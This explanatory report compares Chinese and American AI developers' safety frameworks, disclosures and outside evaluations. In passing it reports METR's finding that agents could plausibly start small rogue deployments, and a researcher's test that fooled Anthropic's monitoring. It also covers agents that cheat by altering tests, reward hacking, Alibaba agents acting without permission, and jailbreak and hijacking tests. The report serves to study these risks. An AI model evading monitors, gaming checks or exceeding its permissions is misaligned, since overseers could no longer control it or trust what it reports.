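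Chinese companies sound more eager than worried about automated AI research. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". These companies may still be cautious, but three of the four American frameworks set thresholds for the same ability, and TC260 has asked for vigilance about it. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not an AI far more capable than people. If that is right, it would help explain why the leaders say little about losing control, and it fits Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers cannot yet feel the risks American companies report.

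American executives have been much more explicit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI progress "should be slower", ETV Bharat reported. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in July for urgent action on the risks of AGI. Anthropic mentioned "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to The Korea Times.

Z.ai had warned investors in its listing documents about the burden of complying with Chinese AI rules. Companies write such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither company's documents simply show what its managers fear. The contrast still suggests which problems each company thought could cost its shareholders money. It also matches what Geopolitechs heard in China in 2026, when people in the industry were mainly concerned about chip restrictions, filing, content rules, AI companions and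 copyright.

### The risk list of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

The Chinese list closest to an American safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Their framework of July 2025 divides severe risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The lab's own assessment of models under the framework covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
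- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming by a model
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

This list leaves out forbidden content and has little in common with the 31 risks that officials check chatbots against. Most of it would be familiar to a researcher from Google DeepMind.

No company has to apply the framework's list of seven areas, so the list is almost no evidence of commercial developers' priorities. Sheehan described Shanghai AI Lab on ChinaTalk as one of the Chinese organisations most concerned with safety. The framework may gain influence later through standards, because Zhou Bowen, who heads the lab, also leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. If that group turned the seven areas into required tests, companies would have to treat them as priorities.

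### Does China worry about the present and America about catastrophe?

This common summary describes the binding Chinese rules and companies' public statements fairly well. Sheehan sees AI regulation following the pattern of China's internet regulation, in which the government first secures control over information, then promotes the technology throughout the economy, and only later deals with its other effects on society. For AI, he dates the first phase to 2021–2023 and sees the rules on AI companions as the beginning of the third. In this sequence, binding rules on a severe risk would come late even if officials took it seriously.

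Biological and chemical weapons also fit the summary. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people in China had long been more sceptical of this danger. He suggested that this was because Americans see their country as the main target of foreign terrorists, whereas the Chinese government thinks of terrorism mostly as a domestic problem. Julian Gewirtz, who was responsible for China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, disagreed with that explanation. He said no government he knew of was as preoccupied with worst cases as China's. He thought Chinese officials worried less because they doubted that AI added much to the means attackers already had, and that this doubt might be fading.

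Chinese concern about these weapons should stay low as models improve if Sheehan is right, and grow if Gewirtz is. There are some signs of growth. In November 2025, the government published an arms control white paper that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", and the regulator's warning about biology followed ten months later. The white paper is weak evidence, however. AI Safety in China points out that China had just co-hosted an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and may have wanted to draw attention to it. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

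The summary is a poor description of the two governments. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety and, by Gewirtz's account, began to take it seriously only in spring 2026, when Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos. In June, it issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as focused on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use. By then, TC260 had listed both weapons knowledge and loss of control as risks for almost two years, though its list was not binding.

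The catastrophic view doesn't represent Americans in general, either. Gewirtz doubted that weapons of mass destruction would be among their top three concerns about AI, and thought harm to children and deepfakes had worried the public more. The "American" side of the summary is mostly a few companies and the researchers around them.

The summary has become outdated fastest on loss of control. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's annual report on China describes a shift in concern from what AI systems say to what they do. The CAICT ranking of November 2025 still fit the old summary, but Xi's speech in July and the regulators' warnings in September did not, because they treated loss of control as a danger requiring immediate action. These changes all came from the state, and companies' statements have changed less.

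In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations, which might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and the article does not call for slower development.

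## What companies publish: frameworks, evaluation reports and research

Developers' publications are better evidence of their priorities than their leaders' speeches. A report on what a model can do takes more staff and computing time than a statement about risk, and it gives critics something to check. However, the law and a company's size also affect how much it publishes.

### The AI Safety Index

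The broadest comparison of published practice is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute issues twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: the five American developers, three from China (Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) and Mistral from France. The institute chose them mainly from a public ranking of models on 11 April. DeepSeek had not yet released V4 and had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition in recognition of its research. The Index omits four of the seven Chinese developers: Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance.

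The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, test results from outside groups, press reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute set no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted. It averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

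The six domains count equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. Existential safety here covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
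| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

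The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But the American scores vary by 2.01 points, from Anthropic at the top to xAI at the bottom. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average would fall to 0.99 and the gap to 0.25 points.

The four Chinese developers that the institute did not grade are unlikely to close the gap with the American companies. They would need to average about 2.57, close to Anthropic's score, for all seven Chinese developers to match the average of the five American ones. A company without a safety framework could hardly score that high.

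Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all received a D in the previous edition, half a year earlier. Meta has since risen slightly and the other three have fallen. Some of these changes may have occurred because the Index added two indicators and one reviewer, so a one-grade drop is weak evidence that a company became less careful.

### Where the two countries are furthest apart

The overall scores hide large differences between domains. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives these rough averages, which come out a little low because a letter can hide part of a grade:

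| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Risk assessment covers a developer's own tests of its models and the testing it allows outsiders to do. All three Chinese companies received an F, and even xAI did better. On current harms, by contrast, Z.ai and Alibaba rank above Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek ties with Meta.

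The order changes because the current harms domain mostly covers what happens once a model is in use. It combines safety benchmarks with privacy, military use, the protection of safeguards and the record of serious incidents. Reviewers marked xAI down because users had reportedly made its Grok model produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. They marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. Incidents like these become public through courts and reporters. Chinese companies face less of this scrutiny at home, so their scores in this domain may be somewhat too high.

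Chinese law also raises the Chinese companies' grades from the Future of Life Institute, which credits all three with labelling AI-generated text because a national standard requires it. Among the American companies, it found a working text watermark only at Google DeepMind. Labelling protects users and shows that the Chinese companies comply with the law, but it doesn't show what they would have done without the requirement.

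The gap is therefore widest where a company has to look for dangers before anyone has been harmed, and it nearly disappears where reviewers judge the model's behaviour and the harm already done. Someone could use the first row in these tables to claim that Chinese developers "do less on safety", and someone else could use the last row, from the same index, to deny it.

### Limits of the Index, and its allowance for Chinese law

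The Future of Life Institute did not adjust any scores for Chinese law. It gave reviewers summaries of the Chinese rules and let them decide what credit the companies deserved. For this edition, it also gave them the relevant parts of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute considers it an open question whether American companies are more likely to keep their voluntary promises than Chinese companies are to follow drafts and standards that do not yet bind them.

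Reviewers had little reason from the summary to be lenient on risk assessment, since no national rule or standard in China requires tests for severe risks. The closest text is a draft standard from Shanghai. It lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the abilities that could make a model dangerous, but its testing requirements cover only cyberattacks.

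The Index's larger limitation is that it relies mostly on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, which hurts companies that publish little about their safety work. It also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, which helps companies that write well about themselves. It could not assess some important practices at all, such as how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft.

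Failing to answer the survey seems to have mattered less. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01. The reviewers had other material on Alibaba, including its disclosures about how its models misbehave.

### A second index with a different order

General secrecy is a poor explanation for the low Chinese grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data and energy use to how customers use the models. Only about a dozen concern risk tests, safeguards and thresholds before a release. The average score was 41, and IBM scored highest with 95.

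In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of its own project, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Meta scored 31, down from 60 a year earlier (Stanford University, 2025). The two Chinese companies averaged 29, compared with 22.5 for Meta and xAI.

Wan and colleagues put seven companies in a middle group with an average score of 36 out of 100. Without DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, the other four (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Amazon) averaged about 41, which was about nine points above DeepSeek. On the AI Safety Index, which is scored out of 4.3, DeepSeek was almost two points behind the average of the three leading developers.

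DeepSeek and Alibaba do better on transparency partly because they describe how their models work. Google, OpenAI and xAI received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing a model's weights discloses much of this information anyway. American companies did better on what happens after a release, including usage data and ways to hold a company to account. Stanford CRFM found that US companies scored higher on average but also had the two lowest scores, those of xAI and the image company Midjourney.

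The figures cover only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports for the project, while its researchers compiled the reports on Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher on the whole, so Alibaba and DeepSeek might have scored higher if they had taken part, although Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI without writing one.

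The average fell from 58 in 2024 partly because the criteria became stricter. On some subjects, almost no company discloses anything. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that disclosed no key information about their environmental impact.

Chinese companies are thus fairly open about how they build a model and much less open about what harm it might enable. Most leading American companies are more open about possible harm than about how they build their models. Both patterns are consistent with commercial interests, since a company that sells access to a closed model wants to protect its design, while one that gives its weights away wants other developers to adopt them.

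### Dangerous-capability results in the model reports

The clearest contrast is in the reports that developers publish with particular models. The Future of Life Institute went through the reports on each company's flagship model of spring 2026 and noted every test for severe risks. This table sets Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards beside the Chinese reports:

| Subject | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Z.ai, GLM-5 | DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max |
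|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help with known weapons not ruled out; below the threshold for novel ones | "High", the second-highest level | No results | No results |
| Cyberattacks | Roughly level with Opus 4.6 | "High" | 43.2% on a public benchmark | No results |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Below "High" | No results | No results |
| Deception and sabotage | Risk "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models, no severe cases | No results | No results |
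| Large-scale manipulation | Still needs substantial human direction | No results | No results | No results |
| Outside testing before release | Britain's AI Security Institute | Five organisations | None commissioned | None mentioned |

The American entries summarise long series of tests. In biology, Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get useful help from the model with a catastrophic weapon. They found it good at pulling together published research but weak on new approaches and in need of a lot of guidance. Anthropic also tested whether the model could design DNA sequences that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. For some of these tests, it used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals could hide an ability. The company could not be confident that the model was below its threshold for help with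 known weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards its policy requires at that level.

In one test, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with human experts on three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures. It set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 12 with doctorates. To test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI used 15 simulated networks and a long search for flaws in real, well-protected software. The model did not reach "Critical", the highest level, because it could not produce a complete working attack on such software by itself. To measure how useful the model is for AI research, OpenAI gave it 20 problems that had each delayed the company's own staff by at least a day.

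Outsiders can dispute these conclusions because the cards explain how the company reached them. Someone could object that a multiple-choice test misses practical laboratory skills, or that the threshold is too high. GLM-5's report gives outsiders much less reasoning to dispute. Its 43.2% score comes from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess cyber risk, but Z.ai reported the score as a measure of its model's capability, without giving a threshold that would have triggered safeguards.

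Z.ai evidently did some safety testing. The Future of Life Institute records that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but the institute found no details of those evaluations. For the later GLM-5.2, Z.ai again published no results of its own on cyber abilities or safeguards.

Moonshot is not in the Index. Remler found that no technical paper on a Chinese model, including those on Moonshot's Kimi models, mentioned testing for biological risks, but his report predates Kimi K3. So DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have all released leading models without publishing the kind of results that Anthropic and OpenAI routinely publish.

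### Is the comparison fair to models that trail?

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more capable than the Chinese models released in the same months. Given CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, DeepSeek's V4 should be compared with an American model from the second half of 2025.

xAI's Grok 4.1 is a useful one. Its report dates from November 2025, about five months before V4 came out, and xAI has the worst record of the American developers. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data at all on automated AI research. Yet the report still gives results on hazardous biology and chemistry, on virology, on hacking exercises, and on the model's tendency to deceive and to flatter. They fill only a few pages. A company could run most of these tests in days with little computing power, since they consist largely of fixed sets of questions.

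The lag in capability therefore does not explain why the Chinese reports contain nothing of this kind. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the lack of simple tests either, though it better explains the lack of expensive tests, such as long attacks on simulated networks or studies with human experts.

The law may explain more, but at most it explains why the weaker American companies continue to publish. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model, and the Chinese companies face no such rule. But xAI published its report on Grok 4.1 before the rule took effect, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already published system cards for years.

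A developer that publishes no report may have tested for biological risks and kept the results to itself, perhaps because it feared that they would attract attention from regulators at home or abroad. Even then, its users, competitors and foreign governments have no results to check.

### What the American reports leave out

The American reports also have serious gaps. None of the nine companies in the Index ran a human uplift trial with its flagship model. In such a trial, one group attempts a dangerous task with the model's help and another without it, to measure how much difference the model makes. Anthropic ran one for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5's system card.

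No company had commissioned a full independent review of the safety evaluations for that model either, so readers have to trust that Anthropic or OpenAI reported all the important results and interpreted them sensibly. This will change from 2028, when a new Illinois law starts to require yearly audits of whether large developers comply with their own frameworks.

Some of the conclusions also rest on judgement. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 could not replace its senior researchers partly because the officer responsible for its scaling policy had watched how employees used the model. That judgement may well be right, but nobody outside the company can repeat it. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests, though it described the changes. It also refers readers to a report on the previous model for many of the details.

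One reviewer found the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and said they did not discuss how they choose the risks. Reviewers also suspected "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than rivals' although the products hardly differ on the largest risks. Both criticisms apply to companies that publish a great deal, so the length of a system card is a poor measure of safety. A company that publishes nothing is not in a better position, because reviewers could find these faults only by reading the reports.

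### Access for outside testers

Outside testers can correct for some of this, depending on what a company lets them see. OpenAI gave five organisations access to GPT-5.5 before its release: the British and American government institutes, and the private groups Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Testers had up to three weeks, and some received a version that was less likely to refuse requests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that this testing was completed only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Meta finished its outside tests before broad internal use. OpenAI offers to pay testers, requires them to get its approval before publishing pre-release results, and has the final say on what appears in the system card.

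METR received the deepest access in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and unpublished information, such as how the companies use those models themselves. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

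With this access, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. Anthropic let METR publish the result even though it reflected badly on the company.

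METR names no Chinese developer, nor xAI, among the companies that gave it access. For a Chinese company, letting an American group study its unreleased models would be politically difficult, just as it would be for Anthropic to admit a Chinese state laboratory. A fairer question is whether Chinese developers let any outside group test their models before release. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external testing of GLM-5 before release, and the institute found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai could have asked Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI, which had already assessed 18 models under their own framework.

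Some companies also reward people who find weaknesses after a release. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that reliably gets round its safeguards on biological questions, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5.5. The institute found no such public programme at any of the three Chinese companies. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but not the behaviour of its models. Rewards for getting round safeguards make more sense for closed models, because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights without tricking the model. They would still be useful for the chatbots that Chinese companies run on their own servers.

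### Research and staff

Safety research is harder to compare because much of it comes from outside the companies. Tse's count of about 31 Chinese groups with several safety papers covers the national research community rather than the work of individual companies such as DeepSeek or Tencent. American totals also include work from universities such as Berkeley and Stanford.

The AI Safety Index includes companies' own research in its existential safety domain, where every company did worst. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three, and put them ahead of the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, received an F, as did all three Chinese companies.

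Companies rank differently on safety staffing than on published frameworks, so counting frameworks alone doesn't show which companies have safety teams. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams, and its reviewers raised both companies' grades slightly for this, though neither has a published framework. xAI has one, but the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

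Alibaba also received credit for publicly disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave. Reviewers thought the company had properly handled an incident in which its agents acted without permission. But the report on Qwen 3.5 Max includes no tests for deception or sabotage, so such disclosure is not yet a regular part of Alibaba's model reports.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, which AI Safety in China covered in October, is harder to classify. A model reward hacks when it scores well in training without doing the task, for example by changing the test that checks its code. METR found that agents at the leading American companies routinely took deceptive or overreaching steps to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. A model that learns to cheat its developer in small matters could be hard to control in larger ones, so work on reward hacking is directly relevant to loss of control.

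DeepSeek's research on coding agents that fake their results shows that the company takes the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show why. Such an agent is also a bad product, and DeepSeek would want to fix it for that reason alone. Anthropic searched records of Opus 4.7's work for reward hacking and included the audit in its published risk assessment. If DeepSeek published how often its released models cheat, outsiders could see whether the research had helped.

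AI Safety in China reported that same month that ByteDance had a new safety department, a sign of effort inside a company that neither index covers. How much the department matters depends on how many people work there, what they test for, and whether they can delay a release. If it mainly prepares filings for the Chinese internet regulator, it would be doing a different kind of *anquan* work from a department that tests whether models help with weapons. ByteDance could afford a far larger team than DeepSeek.

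Employees could tell the public more about such departments if they are free to speak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details of theirs. The Future of Life Institute found no such policy at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI. Even where a policy exists, employees may not be free to speak. Meta has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. Reviewers noted retaliation at Alibaba against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, which could discourage others from raising safety concerns. Accounts like that of the former DeepSeek researcher Tu Jinhao are therefore likely to remain rare.

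## How Chinese and US models behave in safety tests

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes nothing about safety, so their results fill some of the gaps in the Chinese companies' reports. Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, while safety tests measure whether it behaves safely, for example by refusing a harmful request or letting people shut it down. The best American models lead on many tests of both kinds. Their capability scores make them look more dangerous and their safety scores make them look safer, so quoting only one kind of result can make either country look worse, depending on which is chosen.

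### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI combines both kinds of test on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers 15 developers from several countries, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia runs a set of benchmarks and gives every model a capability score and a safety score. It then combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. The simplest formula that works this way, with both scores running from 0 to 100, is:

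risk index = capability score × (1 − safety score ÷ 100)

This version is an illustration, and Concordia may weight the scores differently. Suppose a weak model, A, scores 40 for capability and 30 for safety, while a strong model, B, scores 90 and 80.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 40 | 90 | B |
| Safety score | 30 | 80 | A |
| Risk index | 40 × 0.70 = 28 | 90 × 0.20 = 18 | A |
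| Risk index after an attack that halves both safety scores | 40 × 0.85 = 34 | 90 × 0.60 = 54 | B |
| Risk index with no safeguards left | 40 | 90 | B |

On the plain index, B's refusals more than offset its greater skill. That ranking is fragile. It reverses once an attacker gets past half of each model's safeguards, and it would also have reversed if the testers had scored B's safety at 65 instead of 80, giving B an index of 31.5.

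The last row is the most realistic for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards. If A is open and B is closed, it may be fair to compare A's 40 with B's 18. The formula also assumes that a model with half the capability is half as dangerous, which is often wrong. If a model needs a capability score of 60 to give a criminal any real help, A is harmless however rarely it refuses.

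In Concordia's first report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the period and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. xAI's Grok models got much worse in loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan models got much worse in biology. Hunyuan's rise fits the collapse in refusals that Remler described, although both accounts may rest on the same tests.

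Some non-Chinese models also had weak safeguards. Concordia tried 31 known ways of getting round safeguards, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over the year, the highest index on record rose by 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control.

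In May 2026, AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety on loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse harmful questions but have no equally simple way to stop it from deceiving users or resisting shutdown.

In August, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk indices can rise even as safeguards improve, if capability grows faster. However, Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so a change in method may explain some of the increase.

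### Shanghai AI Lab's zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three risk zones, each with recommended actions for developers. It applies the framework that the lab wrote with Concordia AI, in which a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. Developers can routinely release a model in the green zone if they keep monitoring it. They should strengthen safeguards and control how people use a model in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone until they have reduced its risk.

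The lab tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Nine came from four American developers, eight from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and one from Mistral.

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research without human control | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
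| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out that most models were yellow |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone assigned |

No model reached the red zone. Reasoning ability, rather than the developer's country, separated the yellow models from the green ones on self-replication and deception. The lab also found that newer models had gradually become less safe on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

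*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 of the lab's report (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five of the seven areas again, leaving out collusion and the biology and chemistry area. It tests 13 newer models. Eight are from six of the seven Chinese developers, all except DeepSeek, and five are from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

In the cyber test, ten of the models attacked 32 simulated targets without human help. Seventeen targets had a single known flaw. The others hid vulnerable machines among secure ones, required several break-ins in sequence, or had a protective filter. Each model had five attempts at each target. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the harder groups of targets.

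| Model | Developer | Single flaws exploited, out of 17 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 7 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 8 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 6 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 5 | 0.075 |
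| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 1 | 0.012 |

No model completed the longest chain of attacks. Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of the three targets with protective filters, but their table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. Counting those successes as failures would lower those models' scores but not change the ranking.

This test measures capability, so Claude's first place makes it the most dangerous of the ten by this measure, but doesn't show how careful Anthropic was. Grok's last place doesn't show that xAI was careful, because a model can also score low if it lacks skill or handles the testers' tools badly, not only if it refuses.

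The lab's other findings apply to AI models generally. Newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing opinions. Models trained on data with only 1–5% faulty examples became dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reminders to behave safely gave AI agents only superficial protection against picking up bad habits from their own past work. Training a model to resist manipulation worked better, reducing the shift in its opinions by up to 62%.

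### CAISI on DeepSeek and later Chinese models

Chinese models' safeguards have done worst in the US government's tests, which are run by CAISI. Remler, writing in the online national security journal Just Security, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards "consistently weak". He cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents are easy to hijack concerns a different weakness, because the criminal is an outsider who takes over the agent rather than its user.

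A compliance rate of 100% is strong evidence that the model had no working safeguard against such requests. It doesn't show how useful the answers were to a criminal, which depends on the model's skill, or how other companies' models behave. CAISI began evaluating those models as they caught up. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, and in 2026 it also evaluated DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

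GLM-5.2 wrote exploits when asked but withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so its results were mixed rather than "consistently weak".

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after Moonshot presented the model in July 2026. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests.

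The joint assessment contains no comparable figure for American models. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. The assessment therefore supports the claim that Kimi K3 would help with such work, but it cannot show how often the public version of an American model would refuse the same tasks.

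In the capability tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser exploit test and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3's one success proves that it can carry out the attack, but with only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and triggering an alarm had no consequences.

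Five months before Kimi K3's release, Shanghai AI Lab reported that none of the models in its latest tests could finish its longest chain of attacks. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but both suggest that conclusions about what Chinese models cannot do quickly become outdated.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

Chinese state testers have found weak safeguards too. In July 2025, CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested the safety of 15 code-writing models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

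Although CAICT is under the ministry that promotes the AI industry, it rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models at medium risk or above. But it anonymized most of its reported results, so customers cannot tell which models to avoid. It also tested no American coding models, so the ratings cannot show whether Chinese ones are less safe.

CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a 200% higher rate of harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of "content security" risk. The first result measures how well safeguards withstand an attack. The second is partly about what a model is allowed to include in its reasoning before it gives an acceptable answer, and a Western tester looking for severe risks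 would probably not count that as a failure.

CAICT's tests have since come closer to covering severe risks. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, published in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies to register for evaluations in June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

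### Two Chinese tests of DeepSeek in late 2026

The most detailed results on loss of control come from two Chinese groups that tested DeepSeek's newer models in autumn 2026. DeepSeek paid for one of the assessments, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). This was a change in the company's practice, since the Future of Life Institute had found no public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek that spring. The results appeared in November, too late to influence the model's release in August.

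The other tester, Fangcun AI, is a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University. DeepSeek gave it no money or special access, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Access | Through an interface, with and without added guardrails | Through DeepSeek's public interface |
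| Scope | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation, loss of control, resistance to attacks | 34 tests of how an AI agent behaves |
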